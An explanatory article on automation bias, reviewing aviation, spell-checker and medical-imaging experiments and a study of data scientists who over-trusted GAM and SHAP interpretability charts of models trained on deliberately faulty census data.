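# Automation bias in AI practitioners: why people trust machine outputs they do not understand

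## What is automation bias, and what does a practitioner see when a tool explains a model?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking the evidence themselves. The term took hold in aviation research in the 1990s, when psychologists working with NASA studied how people's judgement changes when a computer monitors the instruments and recommends actions. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence too. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it, and warn that it weakens a user's ability to control an AI system.

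Earlier research on automation bias was about pilots and other operators, who use machines that somebody else designed. Newer research is about the people who build machine-learning systems and ought to be the first to notice when one goes wrong. Understanding it requires some vocabulary from psychology and a basic knowledge of the charts these people look at.

### Two kinds of error

The psychologist Linda Skitka led much of the early work on automation bias. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, a parking sensor stays quiet and the driver reverses into a low post that was plainly visible in the mirror. A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong automated advice even though contrary evidence is available, as when a driver follows the satellite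 navigation past a "road closed" sign.

Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both a driver who follows the navigation system into a wrong turn without looking at the road sign and one who reads the sign but decides that the system must be right. An observer who sees only the wrong turn cannot tell which happened, but a reminder to look at the road would help only the driver who was not looking.

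Both errors are possible only when the person has another source of evidence. A driver who follows the navigation with no sign, map or view of the road to check it against is not biased. One bad outcome does not prove bias either, because an aid that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes mislead a person who relies on it sensibly. Skitka grants that automated aids are generally accurate, and compares careless reliance on them to the careless use of other mental shortcuts.

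### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research from several disciplines, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. By their definition, people trust a system when they expect it to help them reach a goal while the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Lee and See place this attitude in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

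Circumstances often keep people from relying on a tool they trust. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and lack of self-confidence can also lead people to rely on a tool they do not much trust. An engineer with a deadline in an hour may approve a model based on a chart she does not much believe. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

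Lee and See add that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, as modern machine-learning models usually are for the people who work with them. Trusting a system without fully understanding it is therefore not a fault in itself, provided the trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

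The standard terms for reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Their sense of the word involves no malice, whereas in AI policy "misuse" usually means deliberate harm. Disuse is relying too little, which they attribute most often to false alarms. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. Its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As a case of disuse, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Disuse is closely related to algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice.

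Alberdi et al. (2009) object that a word like "over-reliance" suggests a cause, and that a mistaken idea of the cause leads to the wrong remedy. Organizations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. It is safer to use "overreliance" only to mean that a person followed incorrect output from a system, and to treat the reason as a separate question.

### Practitioners and the models they check

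A practitioner is someone who builds, evaluates or deploys machine-learning systems, such as a data scientist, an engineer, an AI researcher or a software developer. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of how data scientists use two explanation tools, explains that this group matters because people cannot debug a model whose behaviour they do not understand, and because developers must be able to justify what a model does when it affects people's lives. A doctor or a loan officer who uses the finished product is unlikely to discover that one column of the original data was wrong. The practitioner usually has the data and the code, and often a say in whether the model is deployed. If the practitioner misses a fault, it reaches everyone else in a system that an expert has already approved.

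The practitioner checks a trained model, a computer program that turns inputs into a prediction using a rule that nobody wrote by hand. A common exercise is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The developer supplies thousands of records that include the answer, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those answers well. The model can then estimate the probability that a new person earns more than $50,000 from their age, education and working hours.

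A model learns whatever patterns its training records contain, including those caused by mistakes. Developers normally test a model on records they held back from training, but if the same clerical mistake runs through all the records, the model can score well on that test and still fail on real people.

This is why people want to look inside a model, but some models are too complex to understand by inspecting them directly. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, and a neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers or far more. A reader could not learn from a full printout of either why the model gave one person 60 per cent. Interpretability tools are software that shows which inputs a model relies on, usually as charts. A practitioner who uses one has two automated systems to judge, the model and the tool, and can accept the output of either without checking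 it.

### How to read a GAM curve

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a form that people can read without a separate explanation. It adds up one curve per input:

$$g(p) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $b$ is a starting value, and $c_i(x_i)$ is the height of the curve for input $i$ at that input's value. The sum adds these heights for all $n$ inputs. The function $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which these heights can be added. For yes-or-no questions, that scale is normally the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

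*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Microsoft's free software package of that name, compares each curve to a lookup table. Anyone with the plots can work out a prediction by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −1.0. The age curve adds 0.6 for a 45-year-old, the education curve adds 0.9 for a master's degree, and the working-hours curve subtracts 0.2 for a part-time week. The total is 0.3, which converts to a probability of about 57 per cent.

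Each plot shows the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. Software usually centres the curves so that zero is the average contribution in the data. The input raises the prediction where the curve is above zero. In Nori and colleagues' income example, the age curve rises steeply between 20 and 50.

Their package includes a modern GAM, the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs and changes each curve only slightly at a time, so that the order of the inputs does not matter. Older GAMs often used smooth curves, but this model's curves consist of steps, so an abrupt jump at a single value remains visible. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which the software draws as heat maps. Nori and colleagues say it is about as accurate as random forests and similar models,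 and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls it completely interpretable. That description fits the model's form, but a given person may still misread the plots.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, trained an explainable boosting machine to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its heart-rate curve showed high risk for abnormally slow and abnormally fast hearts, as a doctor would expect. But between 38 and 125 beats a minute, a range that includes normal pulses, the curve was flat at +0.22 on a log-odds scale, which raises the predicted odds of death by about a quarter. The curve was lowest, at −0.04, for patients with a heart rate of zero.

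Chen and colleagues went back to the data and found a problem that previous users of the dataset had not noticed. The dataset listed a heart rate of zero for the 91 per cent of patients whose heart rate had not been recorded. These patients had normal hearts, and clinicians had either not measured their pulse or not written it down. No patient had a value between 38 and 125, so the model had filled that range by extending what it had learned from the values on either side.

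The curve accurately shows a model that is wrong in that range, but nothing on the plot marks the flat stretch as a mistake. A reader can find the fault only by already knowing something about hearts. This kind of chart has no way to flag faults, so the absence of a warning carries no information. A practitioner who misses the fault because they take a tidy plot as a sign that the model is sound has made an omission error.

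### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Many models have no such curves to plot. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that works on any model. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs as numerical credits. The arithmetic comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a payout among players who had earned it together. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses flat prices as its example. The average predicted price is €310,000, and the task is to work out how far one flat's 50 square metres, second floor, nearby park and ban on cats each moved its predicted price away from that average.

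The effect of one input can depend on which others are already known. In a made-up example, a model uses age and education to predict the probability that a person earns more than $50,000, and its average prediction is 0.24. For one woman, the expected prediction is 0.34 given only her age and 0.44 given only her education. Given both, the model predicts 0.60.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Credit to age | Credit to education |
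|---|---|---|
| Age, then education | 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.34 = 0.26 |
| Education, then age | 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16 | 0.44 − 0.24 = 0.20 |
| Mean of the two (the SHAP value) | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Age and education reinforce each other in this model, so each gets more credit when it is added second. SHAP averages each feature's credit over both orders. The two averages add up to 0.36, exactly the rise from 0.24 to 0.60.

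With more inputs the principle is the same:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one credit per input, only this formula meets three conditions: the credits account for the whole prediction, an absent input gets zero credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

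The number is hard to interpret even with the proof. In the illustration, education adds 0.26, not 0.23, to a prediction that already uses age. Nor does 0.23 measure how much another degree would improve the woman's chances of a high income. The software also has to approximate, because each additional input doubles the number of groups to consider. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent of one another, which can mean averaging over people who hardly exist, such as 19-year-olds with doctorates. Kaur and colleagues note a broader objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the heart-rate paper. She argues against explaining high-stakes models after the fact because the explanation may not accurately describe what the model does.

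Most of this is hidden from the practitioner, who sees a bar or an arrow for each input, showing how far it moves a single prediction up or down from the average. As the InterpretML documentation page *Shapley Additive Explanations* notes, software can also combine the credits from many predictions into a view of the whole model. The result is usually a ranking of inputs by importance. For yes-or-no models, the bars are often in log-odds, so a bar of length 0.5 does not mean a change of 50 percentage points.

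### Explanations from software and narratives from people

A SHAP chart is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method computes afterward. A post-hoc narrative can look similar, but it is a story that a person makes up after seeing a result to make it seem reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call such accounts "crafted narratives".

Anyone can rerun the SHAP calculation and confirm that the credits add up, but recalculating won't test a narrative, which makes a claim about the world. Someone looking at the pneumonia plot might reason that patients with a normal pulse do worse because their bodies have failed to respond to the infection. That sounds medically plausible, and it would stop the search before anyone found the zeros. The story would have come entirely from the reader, since the heart-rate model was a GAM, with every curve visible and no post-hoc explanation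 involved.

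## How was automation bias shown in cockpits, spell checkers and clinics?

To test for automation bias, researchers give people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, make better evidence available, and record what people do when the two conflict. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran such experiments with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. Other researchers have since done the same with office software and medical images.

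### A false engine-fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied whether professional pilots treat automated cues as a substitute for looking for information themselves. The pilots flew in a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The researchers built opportunities for both omission and commission errors into the flights.

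Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press report on the research, describes the set-up. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the display that shows engine readings and warnings to report an engine fire that did not exist. During flight preparation, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would help confirm a real fire.

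Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

In those answers, the pilots themselves judged that a lone warning did not justify shutting down the engine, so they broke a rule they accepted when they shut it down. Without the answers, the shutdown might look like the cautious choice, because a real fire can destroy an aircraft and an airliner can fly with one engine off.

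These flights alone do not show how many pilots would have shut down an engine without an automated system, but a study by other researchers, mentioned in Aviation Today, allows a rough comparison. In that study, 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment.

Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. After a false fire warning, for example, a pilot might recall a second sign of fire that no instrument had shown.

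Such a memory could form in at least two ways. One pilot may never have looked at the other instruments, but later filled in his memory with what such a decision normally involves. Another may have looked, but misread a normal instrument because the warning had led him to expect a fire. Both would sincerely report that they had confirmed the warning. A false memory could also explain how pilots reconciled their actions with their questionnaire answers, since a pilot who remembers two signs of fire has no reason to think he acted on only one.

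This is a problem for any study that asks people afterwards whether they checked a machine's output. It resembles a post-hoc narrative, except that people invent a piece of evidence. An interviewer without a record of what the instruments showed could not tell that the evidence was invented.

### The same task with and without an aid

People who watch many instruments at once miss things even when no computer is helping them. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA tested whether automation makes this worse by giving the same monitoring task to people with and without an aid. They published the results in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

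Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. While using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all.

Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced each event and recommended a response. The aid failed 12 times, missing six events and giving a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways. They had also told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a student could find the right answer by checking the relevant gauge.

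Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Both groups faced the same events, so having the aid must explain the difference in how many they missed. The figure for wrong instructions has no comparison group, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

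Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the first and last rows, and subtraction gives the middle one.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses to the students' total and removed about six. Skitka points out that the total almost exactly matched the reliability of the aid, which was right on 88 events out of 100. By these figures, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have lowered the total if the students had relied on it just as much, though they might well have become warier.

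Relying on the aid paid off for the students on average, but they could have done better by using it as a prompt to look at the gauges and then responding to what those showed. The gauges were accurate and on the same screen. The aided students also didn't put the effort they saved into the joystick task. They tracked the target no better than the others, and rated the whole exercise as equally difficult.

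On average, the students guessed that the aid had announced about 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. They clearly relied on it without trusting it much. On a questionnaire about the aid's accuracy, they would have seemed, if anything, too sceptical.

Other attitudes did correlate with errors. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made their responses more accurate or said that it let them off-load responsibility (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66). The evidence on perceived reliability is inconsistent. Skitka's table of correlations links higher estimates of the aid's failure rate with fewer errors, but the accompanying text states the opposite. If the table is right, the students' behaviour may have shaped their estimates, since they gave them at the end and those who had been checking the gauges would have seen more failures.

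### A business letter and a spell checker

The students in the simulator used an unfamiliar aid on an unfamiliar task. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues (2005) studied a tool that most office workers already knew, the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word. They asked 65 undergraduate and graduate students to correct a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off.

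The researchers had planted 15 items in the letter, five of each kind:

- mistakes that the checker underlined, as it should;
- correct text that the checker underlined anyway;
- mistakes that the checker left unmarked, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

A false alarm from a spell checker can lead a user to change the meaning of a correct sentence. Galletta's team gives the example of "Multiple regression was run", which correctly describes a single statistical analysis. The checker suggests "regressions", and once the user accepts, it flags "was". The user ends up with "Multiple regressions were run", which is grammatical but means that more than one analysis was run.

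The team divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their scores on standardized admissions tests. They expected the checker's errors to mislead mainly the weaker writers.

| Planted item | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake, underlined | Stronger writers caught more | Both groups improved, and the weaker writers caught up |
| Correct text, underlined | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did much worse |
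| Mistake, not underlined | Stronger writers caught many more | Stronger writers missed about twice as many as before and lost their advantage |

The checker worked as intended on the mistakes it could detect, and it helped the people who most needed it. The other two rows show a commission error, in which students made correct text wrong because the checker had flagged it, and an omission error, in which they overlooked mistakes it had not flagged.

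The contrary evidence in this experiment was the student's own knowledge of English. That makes the weaker writers' results hard to interpret, because someone who does not know that "role-out" is wrong has no evidence to neglect. The stronger writers' results are more informative because, as a group, they could find the unmarked mistakes with the checker off, yet writers of similar ability missed about twice as many with it on.

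An earlier report in the San Mateo Daily Journal gives averages for 33 undergraduates. With the checker off, the stronger writers made 5 errors and the weaker ones 12.3. With it on, they made 16 and 17. The researchers must have counted errors differently than in the larger study, since two of these averages exceed its 15 items, and each average comes from only about eight people. Still, as in the larger study, errors rose with the checker on and the stronger writers lost nearly all their advantage.

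### Mammograms with a suggested answer

It is harder to tell whether a machine has misled someone reading a medical image than someone checking spelling, because experts can disagree about what the image shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identifies a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as providing the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

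Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

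| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect without removing it.

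The large gap between the two columns may reflect help from right suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. Suppose a group of radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly without suggestions. If right suggestions raised that to 80 per cent and wrong ones lowered it to 20, a third of the 60-point gap would be a benefit. To separate the benefit from the harm, a researcher needs to know what each person would have decided alone.

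### Counting overturned judgements

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to judge the same images twice. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They looked at stained tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make this estimate before genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative. They usually judge by eye, since counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely.

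Each expert first estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with an AI prediction beside each one. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers then sorted the estimates by whether they fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case of automation bias only when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

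Among 560 aided judgements, the experts switched to the AI's side of the line 67 times. In 29 of these cases, correct advice had rescued a wrong first judgement. In the other 38, wrong advice had overturned a correct one:

$$\text{rate of overturned judgements} = \frac{38}{560} \approx 6.8\%$$

Rosbach and colleagues took this measure from an earlier review of automation bias in medicine, which found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other specialties.

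Raw agreement with the AI would have been a much worse measure of automation bias. An expert who agrees with a correct prediction may have reached the same answer alone, or may have accepted a useful correction. Even agreement with a wrong prediction is weak evidence of bias, because the expert and the software can independently misread a difficult image. If a pathologist was already wrong in the first round and the AI makes the same mistake, the AI has not changed the answer. Counting only correct first judgements leaves out all these cases.

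#### Why 7 per cent is not comparable with 65 per cent

The pathologists' rate of automation bias cannot be compared directly with the far higher rate among Skitka's students, who followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions, because the two percentages have different denominators. Skitka divided by the wrong instructions alone, whereas Rosbach and colleagues divided by all aided judgements, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dividing the students' 3.92 errors by all 100 events gives a rate of about 4 per cent.

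Both denominators are valid, but they measure different things. Dividing by all judgements shows how much damage an aid does in a given workload. That rate falls as the aid improves, so it can be tiny for an aid that rarely fails, even if users accept all of its wrong advice. Dividing by only the cases in which the person was right and the aid was wrong shows how easily wrong advice sways people.

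#### What else can overturn a judgement

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24 per cent one week could easily say 26 per cent two weeks later, which is enough to cross the threshold. The study had no group that judged the images twice without help, so we can't tell how many reversals would have happened anyway. Chance probably does not explain all of them, because the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of about 24 percentage points.

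An expert can reverse an answer without trusting the machine blindly. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the estimates and found that the experts' second answers were close to a weighted average of their own first estimates (weight 0.55) and the AI's predictions (weight 0.44). The researchers call this anchoring, which means that seeing a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it.

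Suppose that the true figure is 20 per cent, the expert first says 20, and the AI says 40. With these weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, the second estimate is

$$0.55 \times 20 + 0.44 \times 40 = 28.6$$

The expert has moved only part of the way towards the AI's estimate, yet a correct judgement has become a wrong one. Averaging two estimates is often sensible when they are independent and similarly accurate, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of about a half as rational. A reasonable policy may therefore overturn some correct judgements. The experts also gave some weight to poor predictions, which was less reasonable, although they gave them less weight than good ones.

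As with the students' simulator, the aid improved average performance. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since everyone did the unaided round first. But when experts changed their answer about which side of 25 per cent a sample fell on to match the AI's, they were wrong to switch slightly more often than they were right, by 38 cases to 29. A hospital could therefore report that an AI tool makes estimates more accurate while the tool also leads to more wrong decisions at the threshold that matters for treatment.

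Time pressure had a mixed effect. Nineteen judgements were overturned with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without. The experts also moved closer to the AI's predictions when they were short of time. With so few overturned judgements, the difference in average error is only suggestive.

### From the laboratory to everyday work

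In the cockpit, simulator and mammography experiments, the researchers decided when the aid would fail, and Galletta's team chose text that would expose a real checker's faults. They needed to know the right answers and to see enough failures in a short session. The error rates depend on those choices. A radiologist might be more or less careful with real software that fails once a month than with an aid that gives ten correct suggestions in a row and then 12 wrong ones out of 40.

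The pathology study comes closer to ordinary use, because its AI made its own mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues trained a cell detector on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from other collections as well. It was highly accurate on about half the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. The study still differed from ordinary use because the researchers picked the images and balanced the cases in which the AI's estimate was too high and too low.

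All the tasks were short. The simulator flights took little more than an hour, the spell-checker study used one letter, and the pathologists saw 20 images in each round. Participants did not have months to learn where a tool tends to fail, and their mistakes did not bring down an aircraft or harm a patient. Real consequences might make people check more, while a long run of correct outputs might make them check less. We cannot tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

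These studies also don't show what people were thinking. A student who obeyed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have seen it and believed the aid instead. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls the first case weak automation bias and the second strong. Even in the pathology study, the experts may have forgotten the contrary evidence, which each had produced two weeks earlier.

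Finally, none of these users had built the system that misled them. Practitioners have more ways to discover a fault, but their checks, such as the search through the pneumonia records, usually take much more work than looking at a gauge. Practitioners also rarely have an instrument they know is right, because the charts they use to check a model come from the same data as the model and often from the same software.

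## Do people who build machine-learning models show automation bias?

In the central study of practitioners, Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a model trained on faulty data and a tool for inspecting it, then recorded which faults they noticed. On average, the 11 people they observed missed more than half of the faults, and some accepted a result that should have alarmed them. In a follow-up survey of 197 people, very few could explain what the tool's charts measured. The study provides weaker evidence on whether the tools caused these mistakes and whether people knew how little they understood.

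### Faults hidden in census data

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong in their daily work. Six problems kept coming up. Five concerned the data, such as missing values or several names for the same category. The sixth was that it was hard to work out how to improve a model from a handful of its mistakes.

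The researchers then built all six problems into the task of predicting from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 11 people, whom MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) identifies as Microsoft employees. The participants had spent an average of two years in their current roles, and most did not know the dataset.

Each participant received a notebook, a document that combines runnable code with charts and text. It contained the data, a trained model and one interpretability tool, which the researchers assigned at random. Six people saw the curves of a GAM from the InterpretML package, and five saw SHAP charts of a more complex model. Both models were correct on about 90 per cent of held-out records. A printed tutorial explained the tool and outlined its mathematics.

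Participants explored the notebook and then answered ten questions, six of which related to the built-in problems. Under the generous marking scheme, any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing the problem.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data | 4 of 11 |
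| Duplicate categories | Split one kind of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, once as a category and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Out-of-date data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
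| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that each person noticed 2.5 problems on average, although the counts in the table come to 2.6. Either figure overstates how well the participants did, because the last two problems were not hidden in the data. Asking whether a model from 1994 still works strongly hints that it might not. The 11 participants had 44 chances to notice the other four problems and did so 11 times, or one in four.

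They were confident anyway. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 mistakes, which most people realized they could not answer well.

### A spike at age 38

Replacing missing values with the average is a common shortcut. It distorted the data here because the researchers did it only for high earners, which made 38-year-olds look more likely to have high incomes.

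Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that the data contain 1,000 people aged 38, of whom 300, or 30 per cent, are high earners. Now relabel 1,100 high earners of other ages as 38. (A tenth of the high earners would be about that many in a dataset of 45,000 people if a quarter of them earned over $50,000.) The share of high earners at 38 becomes

$$\frac{300 + 1{,}100}{1{,}000 + 1{,}100} = \frac{1{,}400}{2{,}100} \approx 67\%$$

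The real 38-year-olds earn what they earned before. Every other age loses a tenth of its high earners, so an age that also started with 30 per cent high earners drops to about 28 per cent. If age were the model's only input, its curve would jump by about 1.6 on the log-odds scale at 38 and fall back at 39.

A bank using such a model would favour a 38-year-old applicant over an otherwise identical person of 37 or 39. Testing the model on held-out records would not expose the fault if those records contained the same replacement, because the spike would then improve the model's score.

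Two kinds of contrary evidence were available. Anyone who works knows that pay does not jump at age 38 and collapse a year later. The notebook also contained the data, and a single line of code to count people by age would have shown unusually many 38-year-olds, 2,100 instead of 1,000 in the made-up example.

One participant, who was using the GAM, pointed out that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and added: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart did clearly show that the model rated 38-year-olds highly. The participant treated this as a fact about people's earnings. (Under the generous marking, "not sure why" may even have counted as noticing the problem.)

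Another participant did run a check. "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" this person said, and gave the top confidence rating of 7. A test of means compares the average age of high earners with that of everyone else. If high earners average 44, moving a tenth of them to 38 gives

$$0.9 \times 44 + 0.1 \times 38 = 43.4$$

High earners are still older on average, so the test matches the general trend in the SHAP chart but misses the spike. This person did check the output, but the check had almost no chance of revealing the fault because it used an average that the fault hardly changes.

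### Reasons for trusting the tools

Both tools are free, public and widely used, and several participants took this as a reason to rely on them. The person who ran the test of means guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said, "I didn't fully grasp what SHAP values were", but noted that the tool was popular and thought its designers must have had a reason for showing them.

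SHAP's popularity is evidence that the software calculates its credits correctly, because thousands of users are likely to find a bug sooner than one person with a notebook. In this task, the software did calculate them correctly. But its popularity was not evidence that the model with the spike at 38 was reliable, because no other SHAP user had ever seen that model.

The participant who accepted the spike gave a different reason. None of this person's other software had shown the inside of a model, so the tool seemed "very transparent" and they trusted it more. Across the group, however, average trust on a standard questionnaire rose only from 3.70 before people used the tools to 3.90 afterwards, a difference too small to mean much with 11 people.

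Most participants said the numbers on the charts confused them, but they kept using the charts. Many also didn't notice that the charts had different axis ranges, so they misjudged how much each input contributed to a prediction. A bar in one chart may represent a much smaller contribution than a bar of the same length in another.

Two of the 11 were skeptical of the tools. One complained that the GAM charts were a visualization, not an explanation. The other, the SHAP user who spotted the mismatched axes, asked whether reading the chart required calipers and wanted to recheck every answer. Kaur and colleagues classify both as disuse, meaning too little reliance on a tool. That label seems harsh for the SHAP user, because a careful analyst should recheck answers after discovering that the charts are easy to misread. The study also did not establish how much reliance the charts deserved.

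### Scrambled explanations

Eleven people are too few to show how common any of this is, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with an online survey, which they advertised on a technology company's internal mailing lists and on social media. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every box. The remaining 197 people took about 44 minutes on average to complete the survey.

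The survey used the same faulty data, models and tools. Respondents could not run code, but they saw the output of commands that the earlier participants had run. The researchers again randomly assigned each person to the GAM or to SHAP. They also randomized whether each person saw genuine or scrambled charts.

Kaur and colleagues scrambled the charts by rearranging the names of the inputs. The inputs that mattered least to the model then appeared to matter most, and vice versa, both in the overall ranking and in the explanations of single predictions. Scrambling should make people doubt the model if they read explanations for their content, but it should make no difference if the mere presence of charts reassures them. The researchers preregistered the comparison, recording their planned outcomes and analyses before looking at the data.

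For both tools, scrambling the charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, and people who saw scrambled GAM charts ended up more sceptical than those who saw scrambled SHAP charts. But scrambling made no detectable difference to how reasonable people found the explanations, how many voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment.

That last result is the most troubling, because deployment is the decision that affects other people. Respondents doubted the model more but approved it about as readily. However, with about 50 people in each of the four groups, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Respondents also weren't committing to anything by filling in a form, and a data scientist responsible for a real launch might act on the same doubts.

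The overall level of approval is more informative than the lack of a difference between groups. Only 18.3 per cent of respondents rated the model's readiness as low and 14.2 per cent were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. Every version of the survey contained the planted faults, so respondents who saw genuine charts also had good reason to hold back.

Many respondents based their rating on experience with other models. One said that the performance figures looked good and that "I would deploy it and see if it works". Others came up with reasons after the fact for what the charts showed. One respondent, who had seen genuine charts, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". An inheritance adds to a person's wealth, but the model was predicting a year's income. Another had seen SHAP charts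 that were scrambled, so they misrepresented which inputs the model relied on. This respondent still explained why being white, married, college-educated and employed full-time in the private sector would indicate a high income, and concluded that this "makes actual sense".

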